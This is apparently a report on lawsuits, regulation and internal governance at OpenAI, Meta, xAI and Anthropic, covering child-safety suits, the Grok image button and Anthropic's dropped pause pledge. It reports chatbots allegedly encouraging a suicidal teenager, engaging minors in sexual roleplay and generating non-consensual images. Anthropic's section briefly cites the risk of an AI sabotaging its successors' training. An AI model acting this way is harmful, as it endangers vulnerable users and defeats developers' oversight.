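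OpenAI has also called ChatGPT a "software based service". Strict product liability covers products, not services, so if the judge agrees with OpenAI, the Raines could lose their strict liability claims, though they could still argue negligence. The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida about another company's chatbot, but lawyers disagree on how to read it. National Law Review writes that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for defendants, says she left the question open. The parties settled before she reached the merits, and her ruling would not bind a California court.

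AI companies can raise two broader defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post, but ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model, and the defence is unlikely to succeed, according to National Law Review. The First Amendment protects speech, but the judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output counts as speech. Even if both defences fail, the family still has to convince a jury that the chatbot's design was a substantial cause of the suicide, and suicides usually have several causes.

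In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and put them on hold until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). Of the eight cases in the request that led to his order, five concerned deaths and two concerned minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four of them the plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against aiding suicide, which would help them prove negligence. Plaintiffs who survived may have a harder time, since some courts require a physical injury. In December 2025, for example, a federal judge applying New York law dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings partly for that reason.

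Coordinating the lawsuits saves the courts from deciding the same preliminary questions repeatedly, but it doesn't decide who is right. A federal ruling in April 2026 was also procedural, with Judge Richard Seeborg allowing the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself, to sue OpenAI in federal court while his mother's estate sued in state court (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

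Four more cases were filed in San Francisco in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father says ChatGPT convinced the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. On 1 December, KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

### An alleged dispute over calling the police

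Other lawsuits concern an alleged clash between OpenAI's safety staff and its executives over a user's account. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed several people in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning". Seven victims or families sued in federal court in San Francisco in April, claiming that OpenAI negligently failed to report the account and supplied a defective product (Michigan Public (2026)).

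OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that later suits went further. The plaintiffs allege that the safety team recommended referring the account to the authorities, and that officials responsible for public relations, including chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, overrode the team. OpenAI disputed this description of its decision-making and accused one of the plaintiffs' lawyers of making "false claims". The main version of events so far comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers, but if the cases reach discovery, the documents may show what the safety team recommended and who replied.

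### The states' suits

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. Attorney General James Uthmeier accused OpenAI and Altman of "suppressing internal safety warnings" and deceiving the public about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October, eight more states each sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These eight states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

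| Suit | Main claims | What the states want |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages and surrendered profits; limits on collecting minors' data; an end to misleading safety claims |
| Eight states, October 2026 (details vary) | Deceptive practices, public nuisance, misuse of children's data | Penalties, damages and profits made from young users who were harmed; deletion of minors' data; changes to ChatGPT; limits on developing advanced models |

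PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* and EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* detail Florida's claims. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) lists the eight states' financial demands, and Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* adds their demand that data be deleted.

The states' main argument is that OpenAI told parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. For a consumer-protection claim, a state usually needs to show that the company misled the public, and doesn't have to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular death. In that respect, the states' cases are easier than the Raines'. The states can also use OpenAI's safety promises as evidence against it. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' examples of a false appearance of safety include the compute that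 OpenAI promised for safety research and allegedly never delivered. Nobody could enforce that pledge in 2024, but a state can now argue that it misled consumers.

At the announcement in Iowa, Attorney General Brenna Bird quoted Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits, and said she and her colleagues refused to accept that. Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of more than 150 AI bills had not had a committee vote. Mike Hilgers of Nebraska wanted Nebraskan parents on the jury, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). Separate suits let each state use its own law, but they could also lead to conflicting orders about the same chatbot. All nine attorneys general are politicians, and suing an AI company over harm to children is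 likely to be popular, which is a reason to read their press releases with care, though Arizona's Democratic attorney general joined seven Republicans in October.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told The Verge that no system was perfect and that the company would keep improving its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The eight suits were still pending in mid-November, when California filed its own suit over OpenAI's agents (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

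### What these suits can change

A jury can award the families damages, but most lawsuits end in a settlement, as *Garcia* did. OpenAI has an extra reason to settle while it prepares to sell shares to the public. A settlement can include product changes, such as stricter default settings for teenagers, but it can also keep internal documents private when a trial might expose them.

These suits came too late to stop the release of GPT-4o in May 2024; the Raines sued 15 months later. A verdict in their favour would make it more expensive for OpenAI to ignore a tester's warning, but the company would still decide whether to release each model.

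Some of the states also want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Arkansas and others have asked for a halt to testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards (Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*). Such an order would put a judge in charge, before any release, of a question that OpenAI's leadership now decides. The states would first have to prove that OpenAI broke the law, and the judge would then have to define "adequate" or "aligned", terms whose meaning researchers dispute. A judge who finds that ChatGPT's advertising was misleading seems much more likely to order OpenAI to change the advertising than to restrict development or testing.

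OpenAI has changed ChatGPT several times since the Raines sued:

- It promised parental controls in a blog post on the day of the filing and released them the following month.
- In January 2026 it began using software to estimate which users are minors.
- In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that very few people still chose it.
- In August 2026 it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, two months after Florida sued and two months before the other eight states did.

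Only the timing connects these changes to the lawsuits. The company was already making some changes without a suit: it had reversed the sycophantic update four months before the Raines sued and added reminders to take a break three weeks before. Its blog post on the day of the filing mentioned recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis. The deaths and the press coverage of them may have influenced the company more than the legal claims did, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

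It is also uncertain how much the changes help. According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, some of the states' allegations may predate the version for teenagers, but the states do not accept that ChatGPT is now safe enough. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, has questioned whether the new protections work as intended.

OpenAI has little reason to say that a lawsuit prompted a change. In California, a plaintiff can't use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict-liability cases. The Raines could therefore try to use the parental controls to show that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer earlier.

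## Chatbot limits at Meta and xAI

OpenAI's directors were able to dismiss Altman in 2023, though he returned after five days. Directors at Meta and xAI are in a weaker position because Mark Zuckerberg and Musk could replace directors who opposed them. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Musk controls xAI. Both companies have faced official action over AI features that could produce sexual content involving minors.

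### Meta's written rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, told staff and contractors which behaviour to treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules allowed a chatbot to flirt with children and engage them in romantic roleplay. According to Global News, which carried the Reuters report, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

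Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay after Reuters asked about them, and said that including them had been an error. In a letter to Meta, the office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the company had used the guidelines internally and revised them only because of the Reuters report. The office also pointed out that the document repeatedly gave examples of chatbots talking to children. Reviewers are less likely to miss a series of worked examples than one bad line in 200 pages.

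The people whose job was to review these rules had approved them, so the case doesn't fit the usual picture of executives overruling cautious staff. One of the reviewers may have objected and lost, but no such objection is public. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked Meta for the papers that would settle this. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), he demanded every draft and final version of the standards by 19 September and said he intended to learn who had approved them.

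Meta later changed the chatbots themselves, blocking conversations with teenagers about romance and self-harm, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

### What safety staff advised in 2024

Emails and messages from early 2024, when Meta released its companion chatbots, show a more familiar kind of dispute. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained them through discovery in a lawsuit against Meta, and a court filing that quoted them became public on 26 January 2026. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), Newsmax's copy of a Reuters report, includes the main passages.

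Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

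None of the documents quoted in the filing were written by Zuckerberg, so the evidence of what he thought is second-hand. In a message from February 2024, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with "at least younger teens" and to stop adults from having romantic conversations with chatbots that posed as minors. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed" and for a public case built on choice and "non-censorship". In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls. One said staff had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, but the managers of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

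Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff warned were capable of sexual interactions. The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even the documents it selected showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage chatbots for romance.

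Both sides can be right, because the staff had made several proposals. Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with Sinha and Davis on chatbots that posed as minors. He seems to have overruled the safety staff on parental controls, though the phrase "at least younger teens" left much undecided for 16- and 17-year-olds. The safety staff also heard about the "Mark decision" from managers who wanted to win the argument and could end it quickly by invoking the chief executive's name. Without a message from Zuckerberg, it's hard to know how closely he had considered the question.

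### What the New Mexico jury and judge decided

Torrez had sued Meta on 5 December 2023, before the companions came out. His case was at first about Facebook and Instagram, and later came to include the chatbots.

The court split the trial in two. From 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury heard claims that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law by misleading young people about the risks of its platforms. The judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who had used a platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. They did not have to decide whether Meta's chatbots were safe or who at Meta had approved them.

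In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part without a jury. The state claimed that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers things like polluted water and blocked roads. Meta answered that it had not interfered with any public right and that New Mexico's teenagers also used other companies' apps (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Meta also said that many of the changes the state wanted were impossible and could force it to leave New Mexico.

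Biedscheid ruled for the state on 6 August. His *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm, including $420 million for treatment. It also ordered many changes to Facebook and Instagram, including a limit of 90 hours a month for each user under 18.

The judgment also covers the chatbots. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, had testified about how adults and teenagers could draw Meta's chatbots into sexualised conversations. Biedscheid wrote that Meta had reacted with "exasperated surprise" to such misuse, although it had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers evade its age checks. He found the misuse foreseeable and ordered Meta to do two things in New Mexico:

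- prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots;
- prevent adults from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

Sinha and Davis had argued for something close to the second rule in January 2024, and Zuckerberg had reportedly accepted it. The first rule is stricter than the position his staff attributed to him, since it covers romance as well as explicit talk and protects every user under 18. But the judge did not order the parental switch that the staff had wanted, and his passage on chatbots doesn't mention their advice or Zuckerberg's part in rejecting it. The court therefore ruled on what the chatbots may do, and the claim that Zuckerberg overruled his staff remains an allegation supported by documents.

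The order on chatbots lasts five years, though that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Biedscheid wrote that his orders do not apply to WhatsApp, which also offers Meta's chatbots. But the paragraph on chatbots names no platform, so the parties may still argue over whether it covers chatbots on WhatsApp. He refused to appoint the safety monitor the state had requested, because the state had been vague about what the monitor would measure. Instead, Meta must report to the court twice a year, and the state can return to the judge if Meta falls short.

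Biedscheid was much more cautious about features such as infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms. He agreed that they could harm teenagers but didn't restrict them, partly because Section 230 and the First Amendment might protect them and partly because Meta was the only social media company in the case, and restricting it alone could send teenagers to its competitors. He raised none of these objections to the chatbot rules. He didn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that a chatbot's answers, unlike the posts in an infinite scroll, are Meta's own.

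Meta said it would appeal. Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

These sums look small beside Meta's other legal bills. Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that another New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion in October 2026, in a separate case about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Meta had also reached a $17 billion settlement with a group of states that autumn. Two months later, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

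### The image button on Grok

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into Musk's social network X. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button that let users edit any image on X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. People used it to undress strangers in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

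Outsiders know much less about the argument inside xAI than about the one at Meta. CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had long been unhappy about what he saw as excessive censorship of Grok. Its unnamed source said he had complained to staff about restrictions on the image generator shortly before the scandal. Three members of xAI's small safety team announced their departures around the same time. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show that they had objected to the button or left because of it.

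xAI answered several news organisations with an automated message that read "Legacy Media Lies". Musk wrote on X that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. X gave a fuller reply. It said that it removed illegal content, suspended the accounts responsible and cooperated with the authorities, and that anyone who used Grok to make illegal images would face consequences, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*. This put the blame on users. But the users could not have edited strangers' photographs so easily if the company had not offered them the button, and the regulators wanted to know whether it had assessed the risk first.

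### How officials responded to Grok

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, was one of the first to act. It contacted X on 5 January and gave the company four days to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. X replied on time. Mann (2026) reported in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission had already ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

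The table lists the main official actions of 2026 by date. Several fell within the same ten days, so the change that followed each one may have had more than one cause.

| Date | Official action | Change by X or xAI | Decision or fine by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom demands an explanation from X | X limits image generation by Grok's account on X to paying users on 9 January | Ofcom opened an investigation a week later |
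| About 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its Grok documents; it opens an investigation later that month | None clearly tied to the order | No fine over Grok |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok | X says on 14 January that Grok will no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing | Both countries restored access within about a month |
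| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X | xAI puts similar limits on the separate Grok app | No provisional finding by 14 October |
| 14 to 16 January | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opens an investigation, then demands that xAI stop producing the images | X's announcement of 14 January came on the day he opened it | A demand from Bonta, not a court ruling |
| By 14 October | Ofcom presses both companies further | Grok stops offering pornographic images in Britain, its companion chatbots stop sexually explicit talk there, and X closes a gap in its age checks | Ofcom narrows its investigation |
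| 2 December | An EU ban on AI systems that undress people takes effect | Too early to tell | The ban is law in all 27 member states |

Announced restrictions do not always work. Reuters found that Grok kept producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

Ofcom could act quickly because Britain already had a suitable law. Under the Online Safety Act, a platform must assess the risk of illegal content before it makes a significant change to its service, and the new button on Grok was arguably such a change. Platforms must also take proportionate steps to keep illegal content away from users. The Act treats an AI image that one user shares with others like a photograph, as Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains. If X broke the law,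 Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, Ofcom can ask a court to block the site.

But the Act does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom said it could not investigate images people made in the standalone Grok service, because of gaps in how the law treats chatbots. xAI restricted that service anyway after talking to Ofcom. The company may have wanted Ofcom's goodwill in the case against X, or it may have been responding to the governments that had blocked Grok.

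Ofcom's investigators also found that users who had not proved their age could still see some pornographic material on X, although this was not why Ofcom had opened the case. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom dropped that part of its inquiry to concentrate on illegal content and on how X handles complaints, according to Ofcom's update of 14 October. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not decided whether it had grounds for a provisional finding against X.

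The Commission has also been slow. It can enforce the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to identify and limit the risks they pose to users. By early December 2026 it had fined three companies under the Act, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. X was fined €120 million, but that was in late 2025 and for earlier breaches. Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported that in July the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies for those breaches. Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions must stand up in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake.

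Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has, and argues that the Digital Services Act should have helped prevent the scandal. She has a point, since the Act already applied to X when the button appeared. But to enforce the Act, the Commission must show that a platform handled its risks badly, which takes a long investigation. The new ban covers the AI system itself and any app that contains one. Companies may no longer put such a system on the EU market, however carefully they have assessed it.

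### Which routes changed the product

Press questions brought the fastest change at Meta. The company withdrew the passages on children within weeks of hearing from Reuters, without an order from a court or regulator. But the reporters could only ask about a document that someone had let them see, and Meta was free to write new rules in private afterwards.

The lawsuit was far slower, taking 32 months from Torrez's complaint to a judgment, which came two and a half years after Sinha's warning. Much of what the judge ordered for the chatbots resembled changes Meta had already announced. The judgment still matters because Meta can no longer quietly reverse those changes in New Mexico. The judge also barred Meta from weakening its minimum protections for teenagers during the five years unless the state or the court agrees.

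Torrez relied on laws that were not written for chatbots. He complained that New Mexico's consumer protection act dated from a different economy and had not been updated since 1970, though the judgment cites a version amended as recently as 2025. Public nuisance is an even older legal concept, and its vagueness helped him because the judge could extend it to cover a chatbot. That vagueness also gives Meta more to challenge on appeal.

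The regulators got Grok changed within days or months without proving that anyone had broken the law. A threat was apparently enough, and Indonesia and Malaysia did not wait for an investigation. The weakness is that X and xAI have admitted nothing and no regulator has ruled on whether the button was lawful. If xAI relaxed the limits on its standalone service, Ofcom would first have to argue about whether the Act applies.

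Only the New Mexico case produced much of a record of the internal dispute. Its filings show what Meta's head of child safety policy advised and when. Ofcom used its formal powers to gather what it called an extensive amount of information, including on how X had assessed the risks, but it has not published the documents. Nobody outside xAI and the regulators knows what staff advised about Grok or when.

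### Whether the founders' control made objections weaker

The phrase "Mark decision" ended the discussion of parental controls at Meta, which is the simplest argument that Zuckerberg's power over the company decided the outcome. The safety staff had no higher authority to turn to. Meta's directors could in theory have overruled Zuckerberg, but he has enough votes to replace them. The same reasoning applies to Musk at xAI, and staff who know this may not object at all.

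Unlike Zuckerberg at Meta, Altman does not have voting control at OpenAI, yet he has the final say on releases and outlasted the directors who dismissed him. A chief executive can evidently dominate safety decisions without controlling the shares. Zuckerberg's voting control would also let him side with his safety staff against investors without being outvoted.

Meta, xAI and OpenAI have each had to decide whether to allow sexual conversations with their chatbots. Meta released its companions over its safety staff's objections. xAI offered companions that would talk in sexually explicit terms until Ofcom intervened in Britain. OpenAI announced an adult mode but postponed it after its advisers objected. These outcomes fit the theory that founders with voting control are harder to restrain, but three cases are weak evidence, and OpenAI had other reasons for the delay.

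Better evidence would show what happened after the staff lost. If voting control matters, safety staff at Meta should be less likely than staff elsewhere to take a lost argument to the board, or more likely to lose if they do. Meta's board papers from 2024 would show whether the directors discussed the companions. Sinha and Davis could testify whether they considered going to the directors and, if not, why not. Researchers would also need the cases in which Zuckerberg gave way, since the state's lawyers are unlikely to emphasize those in a filing.

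For xAI, the first question would be whether the safety team objected to the image button before its release, and what Musk replied. X may hold any written record of this, but the Commission's order requires it to keep its internal documents about Grok only until the end of 2026.

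## Anthropic's dropped pause pledge and the dissent among its staff

Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They planned for outside trustees to choose most of the company's directors, whereas at Meta and xAI the founder can replace the directors. In 2023 they promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced that promise with a much narrower one in February 2026 because it did not want to bind itself alone while competitors carried on. A researcher resigned over the AI race that September, and a senior colleague who stayed said publicly that he was right.

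### The trustees and the directors they elect

Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors who neglect humanity face few consequences. The company therefore created a trust with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets the trustees elect "a gradually increasing number of the company's directors", according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

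Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined them in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would have to act through the directors they elect, who did not have a majority in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed seven board seats. The Trust elected four, but one of those was empty, which left three Trust-elected directors alongside Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and a director elected by investors. The chief executive breaks ties, so to stop a release that Amodei supported, the Trust's directors would have needed another vote, or the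 trustees would first have had to fill the empty seat.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defends this as a failsafe for an experimental structure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that the company had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust agreement is still not public.

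Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public will change the balance of power again. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, including electing the directors the Trust does not choose. The Trust will elect three directors and the other shareholders will elect three. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reported that the Trust will also nominate a seventh, but only with the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei will sit on that committee. Mowshowitz's close reading of the share prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

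The company argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their votes may well protect safety staff from investors who want faster releases, but they offer much less protection if the staff disagree with the founders.

### The officer and the reporting channel

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the day-to-day decisions under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). They make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. The officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, also reviews major contracts, checks that safety work has enough resources and interprets the policy when it is unclear.

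The board and the Trust mostly receive information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the chief executive and the officer to share a decision to deploy with both bodies before going ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has them share their decisions "promptly" after approving a Risk Report, a new document on the dangers of the company's models that appears every three to six months.

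However, the new version gave the trustees a veto they had not had before. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether a decision relies on that argument. Presumably the officer would, and the officer may also have helped make the argument.

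Staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. Under the 2025 version, reports went to the officer, or could go to the board if they concerned the officer's own conduct. Since 2026, staff have also been able to report to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and the board receives quarterly updates on all reports. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly. The policy forbids retaliation and rules out non-disparagement terms that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's exit agreements contained such terms until 2024.

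Employees can use this channel only to report breaches, not to object to a policy they think is bad. The 2025 version also included a promise of ways to raise concerns about the models' "overall risk levels", which is missing from the governance section of version 3.0. However, ordinary staff can now read the full Risk Reports, while most previously saw only summaries, so they can more easily notice a weak argument.

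### What Anthropic promised before and after

The first RSP, from 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Later versions spelled this out by setting capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and assigning each threshold a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The table compares the last version before the change with its replacement.

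| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training needs ASL-3 security that is not ready | Pause training until the security is in place and sufficient | No general duty to pause |
| A released model needs stronger safeguards | Use interim measures that are equally strong, or withdraw the model | No general duty to withdraw it; Risk Reports explain why the benefits justify the risks |
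| A competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own, but must acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic may go ahead; the board and the Trust must approve if the comparison plays a major role |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | The ordinary rules apply | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
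| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | The ordinary rules apply | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |

For now, "highly capable" means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Version 3.0 contains no commitment to delay for models below that level, but Anthropic did promise to keep or improve its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons.

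Anthropic's old pledge was less complete than its reputation suggests. The explicit instruction to pause training concerned ASL-3 security, and Anthropic had already activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The company had never fully defined the levels above ASL-3, so the promise it dropped in February 2026 was a general one, and no one had yet worked out what keeping it would require.

### Who approved the change, and why

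Under both versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. So Amodei, whose decisions the pledge restricted, was one of the two people responsible for proposing its removal. The trustees could advise against the change but not block it. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how the directors voted or what the trustees advised.

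Anthropic did not need a regulator's agreement to drop the pledge. Like OpenAI, it has a separate document for complying with California's SB 53 and similar laws. Anthropic's is called the Frontier Compliance Framework.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a confident claim that they were safe but didn't prove that they were dangerous. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
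- Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as "currently not possible".

The problem of competitors underlies all three. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

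In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called the change the policy's most significant so far. Anthropic has since adjusted the new version several times. In April it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, according to the change log in Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has a separate appendix for the commitments about competitors.

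### Whether a lone pause achieves anything

Anthropic's argument is strongest when the risk is misuse by customers. If a terrorist can get the same help from a competitor's model, withholding Anthropic's model prevents little harm, and Anthropic loses some of its influence over policy and the revenue that pays for its safety research.

The argument is weaker for dangers that begin inside the company. One risk the new policy describes is that an AI system that a developer uses throughout its research could sabotage the training of its successors. A competitor's recklessness doesn't make Anthropic's system safer, and each additional company that runs such a system adds another chance of disaster. A company that gave up sales because it thought its model was too dangerous might also be more convincing to governments than one that published a warning and kept selling.

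Anthropic partly accepts this, since it still promises to delay alone if it has a significant lead. That promise makes sense only if a lone pause can do some good. But the company judges its own lead, and the promise applies only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which it will rarely have while several developers are so close together.

Critics reply that a pledge was never binding if competition is enough reason to drop it. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and pressure from them was always the most likely reason to break the promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that if Anthropic had meant its commitment to depend on other companies, it could have said so. The commenter called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

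I think the commenter is mostly right about the text, though the 2025 version did have an exception for reckless competitors in a footnote.

That exception applied only if a competitor had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not claim in February that this had happened, and it changed the rule instead of using the exception.

The pledge did influence Anthropic while compliance was manageable. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and says it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. But the company rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which compliance might have been ruinous, so nobody found out whether it would have kept the pledge at those levels.

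### Coxon's resignation and the letter on pacing

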